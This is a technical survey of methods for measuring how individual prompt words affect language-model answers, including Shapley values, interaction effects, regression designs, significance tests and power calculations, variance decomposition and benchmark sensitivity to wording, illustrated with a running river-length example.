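Long prompts often contain redundant information. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied documents that state the same fact more than once. In 41–56% of the cases it examined, masking one copy made that copy look unnecessary, even though removing every copy changed the answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) used leave-one-out scores to trace where the claims in a model's answers came from. The scores' AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance. One reason is that a model can often produce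 the same claim from another passage or from memory.

How to score redundant words depends on the purpose. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes giving a passage credit only for what the model can't recover from the rest of the prompt, so duplicates score low by design. A score of zero for "longer" is correct if the goal is to learn what happens when a user leaves out that one word. It is wrong only if taken to mean that the model didn't use the word. Miglani and colleagues let the experimenter group related words, such as a city and its state, and remove them together. This takes no extra runs, but the experimenter has to know which words belong together.

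### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperate. For a prompt, the words are the players. Imagine adding them to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, and recording how much the output changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

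Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ is any subset that lacks word $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score of the prompt containing only the words in $S$.

Two parts can be added in only two orders. If "longer" comes first, it raises the probability of "Danube" from 0.50 to 0.80. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.30 and 0, which is 0.15.

| Part | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
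|---|---|---|
| "longer" | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| "in length" | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| "not" | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "shorter" | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The Shapley values for each pair add up to 0.30, the pair's full effect. But "shorter" gets a value of zero because its effects cancel out. It lowers the probability by 0.30 by itself and raises it by 0.30 after "not". Averaging over orders solves the problem with redundant words but can hide the importance of words whose effect depends on their neighbours.

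Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the words, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra word. To reduce the computation, Naudot and colleagues propose moving a small window along the prompt and computing Shapley values only for the words inside it. The table shows the number of prompts to score, with a window of three words.

| Method | Formula | Nine-word question | Full 23-word prompt |
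|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 10 | 24 |
| Sliding window of $w$ words | $(n - w + 1) \times 2^w$ | 56 | 168 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 512 | 8,388,608 |

If the experimenter has to sample 100 replies per prompt, even the nine-word question requires 51,200 replies. The window misses any interaction between words too far apart to fit inside it. Naudot and colleagues also prove that the window can give different scores to two words with identical roles.

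Random sampling causes another problem. The calculation uses each subset's score several times. If the experimenter reruns the model each time, the scores differ and the Shapley values no longer add up to the total effect. Reusing the first result restores the sum but, as Naudot and colleagues point out, also makes the model look less variable than it is.

The usual way to reduce the number of model calls is to test a random sample of orders or subsets. Malmqvist did this for 100 adjectives inserted into instructions, with five models and 285 multiple-choice questions. With 200 subsets per question, this took 57,000 calls for each model, and follow-up experiments brought the total to about 1.4 million.

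Malmqvist's figures only weakly support the paper's conclusion that a few adjectives account for most of the effect. The ten highest-scoring adjectives accounted for 13% of the total effect for phi-3 and 29% for Llama-3-70B, where equal shares would give them 10%. The rankings were also almost unrelated to those from a second set of questions, with rank correlations of 0.002 and 0.019 for the same two models. The influential words may really differ between tasks, or 200 subsets may be too few to estimate 100 effects. Moving or rephrasing the instruction also changed the scores. When the model was asked to play an expert with the given quality, 9 of 25 effects changed sign.

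Shapley values also depend on prompts with most of their words missing, such as "is the or", where the problems with deletion are worse than when only one word is missing.

### Interactions

A Shapley value spreads the joint effect of several words over the individual words. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, instead give every *combination* of words its own score. Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. The interaction effect of a set of words $S$ is

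$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

For a pair, this is the score with both words minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. For "longer" and "in length" it is 0.80 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.50 = −0.30. The negative sign shows redundancy, since each part alone adds 0.30 and the two together also add only 0.30. For "not" and "shorter" it is 0.80 − 0.50 − 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.60, so nearly all of the effect in that question comes from the combination. Qin and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct token for $v$ instead of the probability, but the arithmetic is the same.

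They prove that the interaction effects, added up, reproduce the model's output for every possible masked version of the prompt. The formula would do the same for any list of $2^n$ numbers, so this is weaker evidence than their finding that the strongest 3–5% of interactions came close to reproducing the model's outputs in their examples. They then used changes in the strong interactions to compare how sensitive 50 open models are to wording.

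A full calculation for $n$ words needs $2^n$ masked prompts, as exact Shapley values do. To reduce this number, Qin and colleagues suggest never masking uninformative words and merging related words into phrases. Treating the river question as four units ("river", "longer", "the Danube" and "the Dnieper") would cut 512 prompts to 16. Search algorithms can handle longer texts by looking only for strong interactions. One of them, SPEX, needs tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reports a method that needs about a tenth as many. The method relies on the observation that when a large group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too.

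### Varying many parts at once

Another approach is to change several parts of the prompt at once and use regression to separate their effects. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) tested how the text before the sum "3+2=" affected two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The text could include one of seven instructions, or none, and any combination of ten worked examples, five right and five wrong. This gave 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts.

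They measured the probability that the next token was "5", divided by its probability after "3+2=" alone. They then fitted the model

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + e$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if part $j$ is in the prompt and 0 if not, $\beta_j$ is the average effect of including it, and $e$ is the error. These separate effects explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. They also correlated almost perfectly with Shapley values (0.97 and 0.997).

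All five wrong examples made "5" less likely in both models. The instructions had less predictable effects. "Pretend you're a math expert" slightly helped Mistral-7B (0.045) but hurt GPT-OSS-20B more than any other part of the prompt (−3.057). Both models did slightly better with the instruction to subtract when adding.

A simple sum of effects can still be far off. The score for "3+2=" alone is 1 by definition, but the regression estimated it as 1.6 for Mistral-7B and 3.3 for GPT-OSS-20B. Adding interactions between examples raised the explained variation to as much as 86% for Mistral-7B and 80% for GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the selected interactions between two wrong examples were positive, meaning that the two together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. The experiment covers one arithmetic problem and two models, and it measures the effects of whole sentences and equations,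 so the percentages may not apply to single words.

The same design works for synonyms. Making or not making each of the five close replacements in the river question gives 2⁵ = 32 versions, all grammatical. With 19 runs of each version, or 608 in total, each replacement appears in 304 runs and is absent from 304. Testing the replacements one at a time with a similar number of runs would give about 100 runs with each replacement and 100 without it. But each effect is an average over all the other wordings, so it may differ from the effect in the original question.

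For longer prompts, *ContextCite* (2024) removes each part at random with probability 1/2 and fits a regression that sets most effects to zero. When a response depends on only a few parts, the number of prompts needed grows slowly with the length of the text, and 32 were enough in its tests. The method handles redundancy as poorly as leave-one-out does. In *Cited but Unused*, it had an AUROC of 0.507 on one model, no better than chance. It also normally removes sentences or passages, and deleting half the *words* of a short question would leave very little to answer.

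### Whether models know which words influence them

Asking the model which words mattered would take much less computation than any of these methods. Jiang and colleagues tested whether models identify the influence of words that measurably affected their output. They used two Qwen and two Gemma models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on maths problems (GSM8K), questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and exam questions (MMLU).

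In one test, researchers deleted single words from a model's written reasoning to find those whose removal changed the most probable next word. They then marked each of these words and asked the same model whether removing it would change the next word. The Qwen models wrongly answered "no" for 31–80% of these words, depending on the model and dataset, and the Gemma models for 11–46%.

The other test used the leave-one-out score for prompt words. For every word with an influence of at least 0.1, the researchers asked the model whether its response depended on that word. The table shows how often the model answered no.

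| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 30% | 68% | 46% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 39% | 18% | 25% (of only 8 words) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 27% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10% | 20% | 9% |

The models usually did better on words with more influence. On TruthfulQA, Gemma-3-27B denied none of the 24 words with an influence of 0.5 or more. The share that Qwen-3.5-4B denied fell from 68% to 29% at that threshold, though only 17 words remained. Qwen-3.5-9B was an exception on GSM8K, where the share it denied rose to 44%.

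These results probably underestimate how well the models can identify words that affect their answers. In the reasoning test, a tiny effect can be enough to change the most probable word. In one example, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, which put it behind "significant" at 12.1%. Neither word was likely, so even a model that predicts its own behaviour well might have answered "no". In the prompt test, the instructions described words such as "the" and "and" as almost always filler. The model also had to judge whether the response used the word's meaning, not whether deleting the word would change the response's probability. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this wording favours "no" for such words and that they didn't try a neutral version. The percentages also cover only words that had an effect, so they don't show whether the models can distinguish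 these words from words that had none.

Three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 words that Qwen-3.5-4B had called irrelevant in the reasoning test, with only one reviewer per word, and judged 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning. This supports the claim that words with little relevance can affect the output, but it doesn't measure the model's self-knowledge, because the reviewers judged each word's relevance and not its effect.

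The models' judgements were still useful. When Jiang and colleagues blocked the most influential prompt word that Qwen-3.5-4B had called irrelevant, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.3% to 81.2%. The gain was much smaller for Gemma-3-12B, from 86.5% to 87.8%. When they blocked the most influential word whether or not Qwen had called it irrelevant, Qwen's accuracy fell to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number needed for the calculation. A high influence score therefore can't show whether a word *should* have affected the answer.

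The models may have been judging relevance as any reader would, without special insight into their own processing. GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which had no access to the internals of the Qwen and Gemma models, gave broadly similar judgments of the same words. When either of them was used instead of Qwen-3.5-4B to choose which word to block, accuracy rose slightly further, to about 83%.

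## Separating a word's effect from random variation

A model's answers to the same prompt vary between runs, so running the original and edited prompts once each can't show whether the edit had an effect, even a large one. Suppose the model answers "Danube" 86% of the time with "longer" and 68% of the time with "lengthier". The two answers will then differ 37% of the time (0.86 × 0.32 + 0.14 × 0.68). If the edit had no effect and both prompts produced "Danube" 86% of the time, the answers would still differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A changed answer is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with this large effect as with none.

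An unchanged answer is equally weak evidence, because the answer stays the same in 63% of trials even with an effect this large. In about a quarter of the trials where the answer does change, it changes from "Dnieper" to "Danube", which makes the edit seem to help.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) write in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that studies of prompt robustness typically sample one reply per prompt version, so they risk mistaking sampling noise for an effect of the wording. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a protocol that repeats each prompt about 100 times and records the whole distribution of results.

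### A test for two sets of answers

Suppose the experimenter runs each prompt 50 times and gets "Danube" 43 times with "longer" and 34 times with "lengthier", a difference of 18 percentage points. If the edit had no effect, both sets would come from the same distribution, and the best estimate of its "Danube" share would be 77 out of 100. The z-score divides the observed difference by the typical size of a chance difference:

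$$z = \frac{0.86 - 0.68}{\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 \times (1/50 + 1/50)}} = \frac{0.18}{0.0842} = 2.14$$

If the edit had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time. This p-value of 0.03 is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but it is not the probability that the edit has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 34 points, so the effect could be trivial or very large.

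The same test applies to the earlier example with 100 runs per prompt. The drop from 80 to 74 with "lengthier" gives a z-score of 1.0 and a p-value of 0.31, so it could easily be chance. The drop from 80 to 22 with "shorter" gives a z-score of 8.2.

The test assumes that the runs are independent and that only the wording differs between the two sets. If the experimenter runs all the trials of the original prompt first, a model update halfway through would look like an effect of the edit. Running the two prompts in random order avoids this.

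### Testing several words

If "lengthier" is one of nine edits, one for each word of the question, the chance of at least one false alarm in nine independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. The p-value of 0.03 is above this threshold, and the confidence interval at the corrected level, −5 to 41 points, includes zero.

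The correction depends on what the experimenter set out to test. An experimenter who planned only the "lengthier" comparison can use a significance threshold of 0.05, but one who tried nine edits and reports the most striking result needs a stricter threshold that accounts for all nine.

The nine tests are not fully independent, because they all use the same 50 runs of the original prompt. If "Danube" came up unusually often in those runs by chance, every edit would look harmful. The Bonferroni correction is still valid, but the experimenter should not count nine drops as nine separate pieces of evidence.

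Prompt rankings are also noisy. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) compared prompts under different random seeds. Even with 200 test examples, the prompt that ranked first most often typically did so in no more than 60% of conditions. The word with the largest measured effect may also change from one experiment to the next.

### How many runs are enough

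The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. With 50 runs per prompt, the power to detect a true difference of 18 points is only about 59%, or 28% at the corrected threshold. For a chosen power, the number of runs needed for each prompt is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two "Danube" shares, $\alpha$ is the significance threshold and $1-\beta$ is the power. For 80% power at a threshold of 0.05, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and their sum squared is 7.85. The sum in square brackets is 0.1204 + 0.2176 = 0.338. This gives 7.85 × 0.338/0.0324, or about 82 runs per prompt. At the corrected threshold, 1.96 becomes 2.77 and the answer rises to about 137. The original and nine edited prompts then need 1,370 calls.

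Smaller effects need many more runs. The table assumes that the original share is 0.86.

| Share with the edit | Difference | Runs per prompt, one test | Runs per prompt, nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 18 points | 82 | 137 |
| 0.77 | 9 points | 289 | 480 |
| 0.83 | 3 points | about 2,280 | about 3,800 |

An experimenter who chooses the sample size for a second study by assuming the 18-point difference observed in the first will probably run too few samples. Differences that reach significance in a small study tend to be overestimates, because the true effect is often too small to reach the threshold unless random variation inflates it.

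Every comparison uses the original prompt, so running it more often than the edited prompts saves some calls without losing statistical power. With nine edits, 226 runs of the original and 113 of each edit make 1,243 calls in total.

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends sampling until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the budget runs out, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that its estimates of how often models fail settled after roughly 20–50 samples per prompt. That is too few to measure the effect of most one-word edits. If 43 of 50 runs return "Danube", the 95% margin of error on that share is still about 10 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 185 runs.

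Experimenters should stop collecting runs when the confidence interval is narrow enough. If they instead check the p-value after every few runs and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05, they will find an effect in far more than 5% of the experiments where the word has none.

### Comparing free-text answers

Counting works for the river question because there are only two likely answers. Replies to an open question may all differ in wording, so an experimenter first needs a way to tell how similar they are. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a method called distribution-based perturbation analysis:

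1. Sample $k$ responses to the original prompt and $k$ to the edited one.
2. Convert each response into an embedding and compute the similarity of pairs of responses. One set of similarities compares original responses with each other, and the other compares original responses with edited ones.
3. Measure how far the two sets differ. The researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
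4. Pool the $2k$ responses, split them at random into two new groups of $k$, and repeat steps 2 and 3. After many such shuffles, the p-value is the share of them in which the divergence was at least as large as the real one.

The last step is a permutation test. If the edit had no effect, the labels "original" and "edited" would be arbitrary, and shuffling them would make no systematic difference. The test therefore requires no assumptions about the shape of the distributions and no more calls to the model.

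Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. With GPT-4, none of four medical roles changed the responses significantly. The researchers expected four other roles to change the responses. Comedian and AI conference reviewer did so significantly, but child and robot from the future did not. The divergence for the medical roles was 0.20–0.25, so a divergence can be well above zero without the effect being significant.

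The conclusions depend heavily on the choice of embedding model and distance measure. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all four did with each of three other embedding models. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that p-values and effect sizes are sensitive to the choice of embedding. Across six ways of measuring the distance between distributions, the number of roles with a significant effect ranged from two to all eight. An instruction to act as a doctor probably changes the replies at least slightly, so a sensitive enough test will always find a significant difference. Judging whether that difference matters requires an effect size that readers can interpret.

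Longer prompts also made effects harder to detect. None of the eight roles had a significant effect in prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, and the effect of changing a single word may be even harder to detect at that length.

### Energy distance

Step 2 of the method doesn't compare responses to the edited prompt with each other, so it can miss a large effect. Suppose the original prompt produces "Danube" and "Dnieper" equally often and the edited prompt always produces "Danube". Two responses to the original prompt agree half the time. A response to the original prompt and a response to the edited prompt also agree half the time, so the two sets of similarities look the same and the test finds no effect.

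The energy distance includes the missing comparison. For original responses $X$ and $X'$, edited responses $Y$ and $Y'$, and a distance $d$ between any two responses, it is

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)] - \mathbb{E}[d(X,X')] - \mathbb{E}[d(Y,Y')]$$

That is, it doubles the average distance between the two prompts' responses and subtracts the average distances within each prompt's own responses.

If the distance is 0 for the same river and 1 for different rivers, the formula simplifies. With "Danube" shares of $p$ and $q$, the average distance between prompts is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$ and the averages within them are $2p(1-p)$ and $2q(1-q)$, so

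$$E = 2(p-q)^2$$

For the river question, the energy distance is 2 × 0.3704 − 0.2408 − 0.4352 = 2 × 0.18², or about 0.065. In the example with an even split, it is 0.5, so the test now detects the change.

The experimenter can also apply a permutation test to the river counts by pooling the 77 "Danube" and 23 "Dnieper" answers and splitting them at random into two groups of 50. The groups differ by at least nine "Danube" answers in about 5.6% of splits, so the p-value is 0.056, compared with 0.03 from the z-score. The z-score approximates whole-number counts with a smooth curve, and with 50 runs the approximation is rough. By the permutation test, the result narrowly misses the threshold even without a correction for nine words.

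The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. Rauba and colleagues count the real arrangement along with the shuffles, so with 500 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. That is low enough for testing nine words, but a prompt of 100 words has a corrected threshold of 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 shuffles.

Energy distance also works for stated confidence, with the absolute difference between two numbers as the distance. Suppose a model always states 80 before an edit, and states 70 and 90 equally often after it. The average is still 80, but the energy distance is 2 × 10 − 0 − 10 = 10 rather than 0.

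### Applying the method to every word

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) score each word of a prompt using a method they call distribution-based sensitivity analysis. They replace the word with several close alternatives, one at a time, and use energy distance to measure how much the responses differ from those to the original prompt. The word's score is the average distance over all the alternatives and every place where the word occurs.

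The definition refers to nearest neighbours in embedding space, which would risk replacing "longer" with "shorter". In practice, the researchers asked GPT-4 for synonyms. For "Defendant", the alternatives were "Accused", "Respondent" and "Litigant". The published code draws 40 responses per prompt by default. With three synonyms for each of the nine words in the river question, this would take 1,120 responses, including 40 to the original question.

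In a clinical example, the researchers listed the five words with the largest effects on a model's advice about a patient, and none of the effects was significant. They conclude that this "confirms the LLM's stability", but a non-significant result is weak evidence of stability because the test may have had too little power, as with 50 runs of the river question. Supporting a claim of stability would require a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter.

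Rauba and colleagues also ranked the words by score for seven models and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They interpret the low correlations as differences between the models, but noise could also produce them. If most words have little effect, their order is largely random, and two sets of runs from the same model would also disagree. Splitting each model's runs in half and correlating the two rankings would show how much agreement to expect from a single model.

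### Three weak points

Pairwise similarities are not independent, because each response appears in many pairs. The 50 original responses form 1,225 pairs with each other and 2,500 with the 50 edited responses, and one unusual response affects 99 pairs. In the river example, 75.4% of pairs within the original set agree, compared with 63.0% of pairs across the two sets. Treating each pair as a separate observation gives a z-score of 7.6 instead of 2.14, and a p-value below one in a trillion.

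*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) describes the first version of the method, which shuffles the similarity scores. The 2025 version instead shuffles the responses and recomputes the similarities, because the scores are correlated. Results from the first version should therefore be read with care. The 2024 paper reports that 5% of meaning-preserving rewordings had a significant effect on GPT-3.5, 15% on GPT-4 and 45% on a small model built to write image prompts. Chance alone should make about 5% of rewordings appear significant, but only if the test is valid.

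The second weakness is in the paper on individual words. Its formula for similarities within the original set includes each response paired with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. With 50 responses, 50 of the 2,500 ordered pairs are self-pairs, and they raise the average agreement from 75.4% to 75.9%. With five responses, a fifth of the pairs would be self-pairs, and the original set would then look more consistent than the comparison between prompts even if the edit had no effect.

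Including self-pairs, in which a response is compared with itself, also inflates the energy distance. With 50 runs per prompt and a true "Danube" share of 0.77 for both prompts, the expected distance is 0.014, so that is the baseline for the observed 0.065. Self-pairs don't affect a p-value computed by shuffling responses between two groups of equal size, because every shuffle includes the same number of them.

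The paper's text also gives the energy formula with similarities instead of distances, which reverses the score's sign. With that formula, the river question would score −0.065, and larger effects would score lower. The code in the appendix correctly uses distances.

The third weakness is that the method averages the p-values for a word's alternatives. If three synonyms have p-values of 0.001, 0.40 and 0.70, the average is 0.37, which hides strong evidence that the first synonym has an effect. An average of p-values is also not a p-value. If there is no effect and the three tests are independent, the average falls below 0.05 only 0.06% of the time, so the test is much stricter than it appears. This further weakens the clinical example. It is better to average the energy distances, do the same in every shuffle, and compute a single p-value from the averages.

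### Variation from the question, the wording and the run

A significance test assesses one edit. To find out how much wording matters overall, researchers compare it with other sources of variation. Romanou and colleagues start from a formula with three parts. Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $D$, $P$ and $R$ stand for the question, the wording and the run:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D])}_{\text{question}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D,P])]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D,P}[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)]}_{\text{run}}$$

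The first part is large if some questions are harder than others. The second is large if accuracy on the same question changes with the wording. The third is the remaining variation between answers to the same question with the same wording.

The river example has only one question, so the first part is zero. The two wordings have accuracies of 0.86 and 0.68, each 0.09 from their average, so the wording part is 0.09², or 0.0081, about a fifth of which is itself sampling noise. The run part is the average of 0.1204 and 0.2176, or 0.169. Wording explains only about 5% of the total of 0.1771, despite the 18-point difference in accuracy, because single right-or-wrong answers vary so much from run to run.

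The percentage also depends on what else varies. The table adds a second question that the model gets right 30% of the time with either wording.

| Source | River question alone | With the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0 | 0.0552 (22%) |
| Wording | 0.0081 (5%) | 0.0041 (2%) |
| Run | 0.1690 (95%) | 0.1895 (76%) |
| Total | 0.1771 | 0.2488 |

Wording now explains only 2% of the variance, although "lengthier" has exactly the same effect on the river question as before.

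An experimenter who runs each wording only once can't separate the variance due to wording from the variance between runs. In the two-question example, the two together would make up 78% of the variance, and attributing all of it to wording would overstate wording's share by a factor of almost 50. This is why Romanou and colleagues call their estimate, which reaches about half of the variance for some models, an upper bound. They assume that the variance between runs is close to zero because their models generated answers almost deterministically.

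Averaging over runs increases wording's share of the variance. If an evaluator picks one of the two river wordings at random, runs it 50 times and reports the average accuracy, the variance between runs shrinks to 0.169/50, or 0.0034. The variance from wording stays at 0.0081 however many times that wording is run, so with 50 runs it accounts for 71% of the variance in the reported average.

Published percentages therefore depend on the study's design. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, but only 4% of the variance in their number. Differences between repeated runs of the same model and prompt explained 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in number. The prompts ranged from one with added spelling errors to one that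 gave the model a creative persona, so the 36% does not apply to one-word edits.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), Messing analysed average accuracy on MMLU's exam questions. Differences between questions explained about 80% of the variance in that average, and the terms involving the prompt explained 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. With a fixed budget, asking each question three times led to 1.6–2.4 times as much error as a design that added questions first and then wordings. But repeated runs are the only way to reduce the noise when measuring the effect of one word in one question.

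How much of the variation the prompt explains also depends on the outcome measured. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analysed the score a model gives its next token rather than accuracy. For all but two small models, the prompt template explained more of the variation than the question did. This does not contradict the small shares found for accuracy, because a template can raise or lower a token's score without changing which answer scores highest.

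*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes about 1% of the variance to repeated runs and leaves about a quarter unexplained. The 1% seems to cover only shifts that affect a whole run of the benchmark. Chance changes in individual answers would fall into the unexplained part, so the 1% does not show that individual answers are stable.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reduces the number of calls by measuring random variation and variation from wording separately. It runs one wording with 10 random seeds, then 30 wordings at a temperature of 0. This takes 40 calls per question, instead of the 300 needed to run every wording with every seed. But the two results are hard to compare, because answers at temperature 0 don't show how far a rewording moved the probabilities.

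### How many rewordings to sample

More wordings reduce the part of the error that more runs can't. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a procedure for choosing the number:

1. Set the largest acceptable error and the acceptable chance of exceeding it. They suggest 0.01 (one percentage point of accuracy) and 0.1.
2. Define the set of rewordings that keep the meaning, such as paraphrased instructions or different separators between answer options.
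3. Run a reference model on a large random sample of rewordings, 100 in their experiments, and treat the resulting mean and variance as the truth. Then draw smaller subsets and find the smallest size whose estimates are nearly always within the acceptable error.
4. Test every model on that number of random rewordings and report the distribution of scores, not one score.

Suppose a model's accuracy varies across rewordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. Estimating the mean to within 1 point 95% of the time requires (1.96 × 3)², or about 35, rewordings. The procedure would give only about 26, because it draws its subsets from the same 100 rewordings whose mean it takes as the true value. A subset of all 100 would therefore have no measured error. A larger reference sample reduces this bias but requires more model runs.

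In another respect, the procedure is stricter than its settings imply. When the acceptable chance of exceeding the limit is set to 10%, it uses the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the errors. Because the errors are absolute values, only those above the 95th percentile are too large, so the actual chance is 5%.

Lior and colleagues found that the number of rewordings needed varied with both the model and the benchmark, so no single number suits every study. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests that a small model can provide a cautious estimate for a larger related one. Their comparison across models also mixes the effects of wording and random sampling, because they ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 and Llama-3.3-70B at 0. A larger share of GPT-4o's variation may therefore come from sampling.

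The procedure measures average accuracy over a benchmark, not the effect of one word. For the river question, the five close replacements allow only 32 combinations, so an experimenter can test them all.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully remove the variance between runs, because server load can change the order in which numbers are added, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. For example, a computer that keeps four significant digits rounds 1000 + 0.4 to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1001.

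Models that reason before answering are especially prone to random variation, because rounding can change a word wherever two tokens are almost tied, and one different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

Yuan and colleagues, whom Messing cites, found that benchmark accuracy at temperature 0 varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. When runs vary that much, a one-word edit tested once would have to change accuracy by much more than nine points to be distinguishable from random variation.

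Even perfectly repeatable output would not show most of what an edit does to the probabilities. Messing adds that in long reasoning, an early choice may lead to an answer that is not typical of the model's full distribution. Experimenters who have to use temperature 0 should still run the unedited prompt more than once.

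## How far answers move under small wording changes, and why

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that minor formatting changes could move a language model's accuracy by up to 76%, according to *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Newer studies mostly report smaller effects, such as changes of several points in accuracy from heavy typing errors and almost no change from paraphrases. But these are averages over many questions, and the answer to a single question can change even when the average doesn't.

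### Accuracy on edited benchmarks

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, TruthfulQA and four sets of science, maths and logic questions), using the original questions and versions changed by each of 15 edits. Two models were commercial, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning). The other six were open Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows five models' accuracy on the original questions and the points they lost with six of the edits. A negative number is a gain.

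| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy (%) | 78.6 | 74.0 | 81.5 | 66.4 | 43.5 |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Function words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Stray runs of spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Words split in two | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| Words paraphrased | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −2.7 |
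| Quotation marks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 21.6 |

None of these is a one-word edit. The typos, for example, affect about half the words in each question. The paraphrases come closest to a one-word swap such as "lengthier" for "longer", and for seven of the eight models they lowered scores by less than one point or raised them. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

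The paper's headline figure, a fall in average performance of up to about 21%, comes from the bottom right cell of the table, where the weakest model was given prompts with five quotation marks at each end. It is therefore little evidence of how changing words affects performance.

Ten of the twelve edits other than padding lowered GPT-5's score by 3.6 to 5.7 points, although they ranged from extra spaces around punctuation to a complete rewording. If the edits caused these drops, their effects should have varied more. Something else may have differed between the runs, and a second run of the unedited questions would have shown whether it did.

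Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each edit. The ranking changed in 63% of cases. A swap between two models with nearly equal scores counts as a change, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The correlation between the old and new rankings is more informative because it measures how much the order changed. It is 0.94 when two neighbouring models swap places. Without worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.87 for paraphrased words, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for added line breaks.

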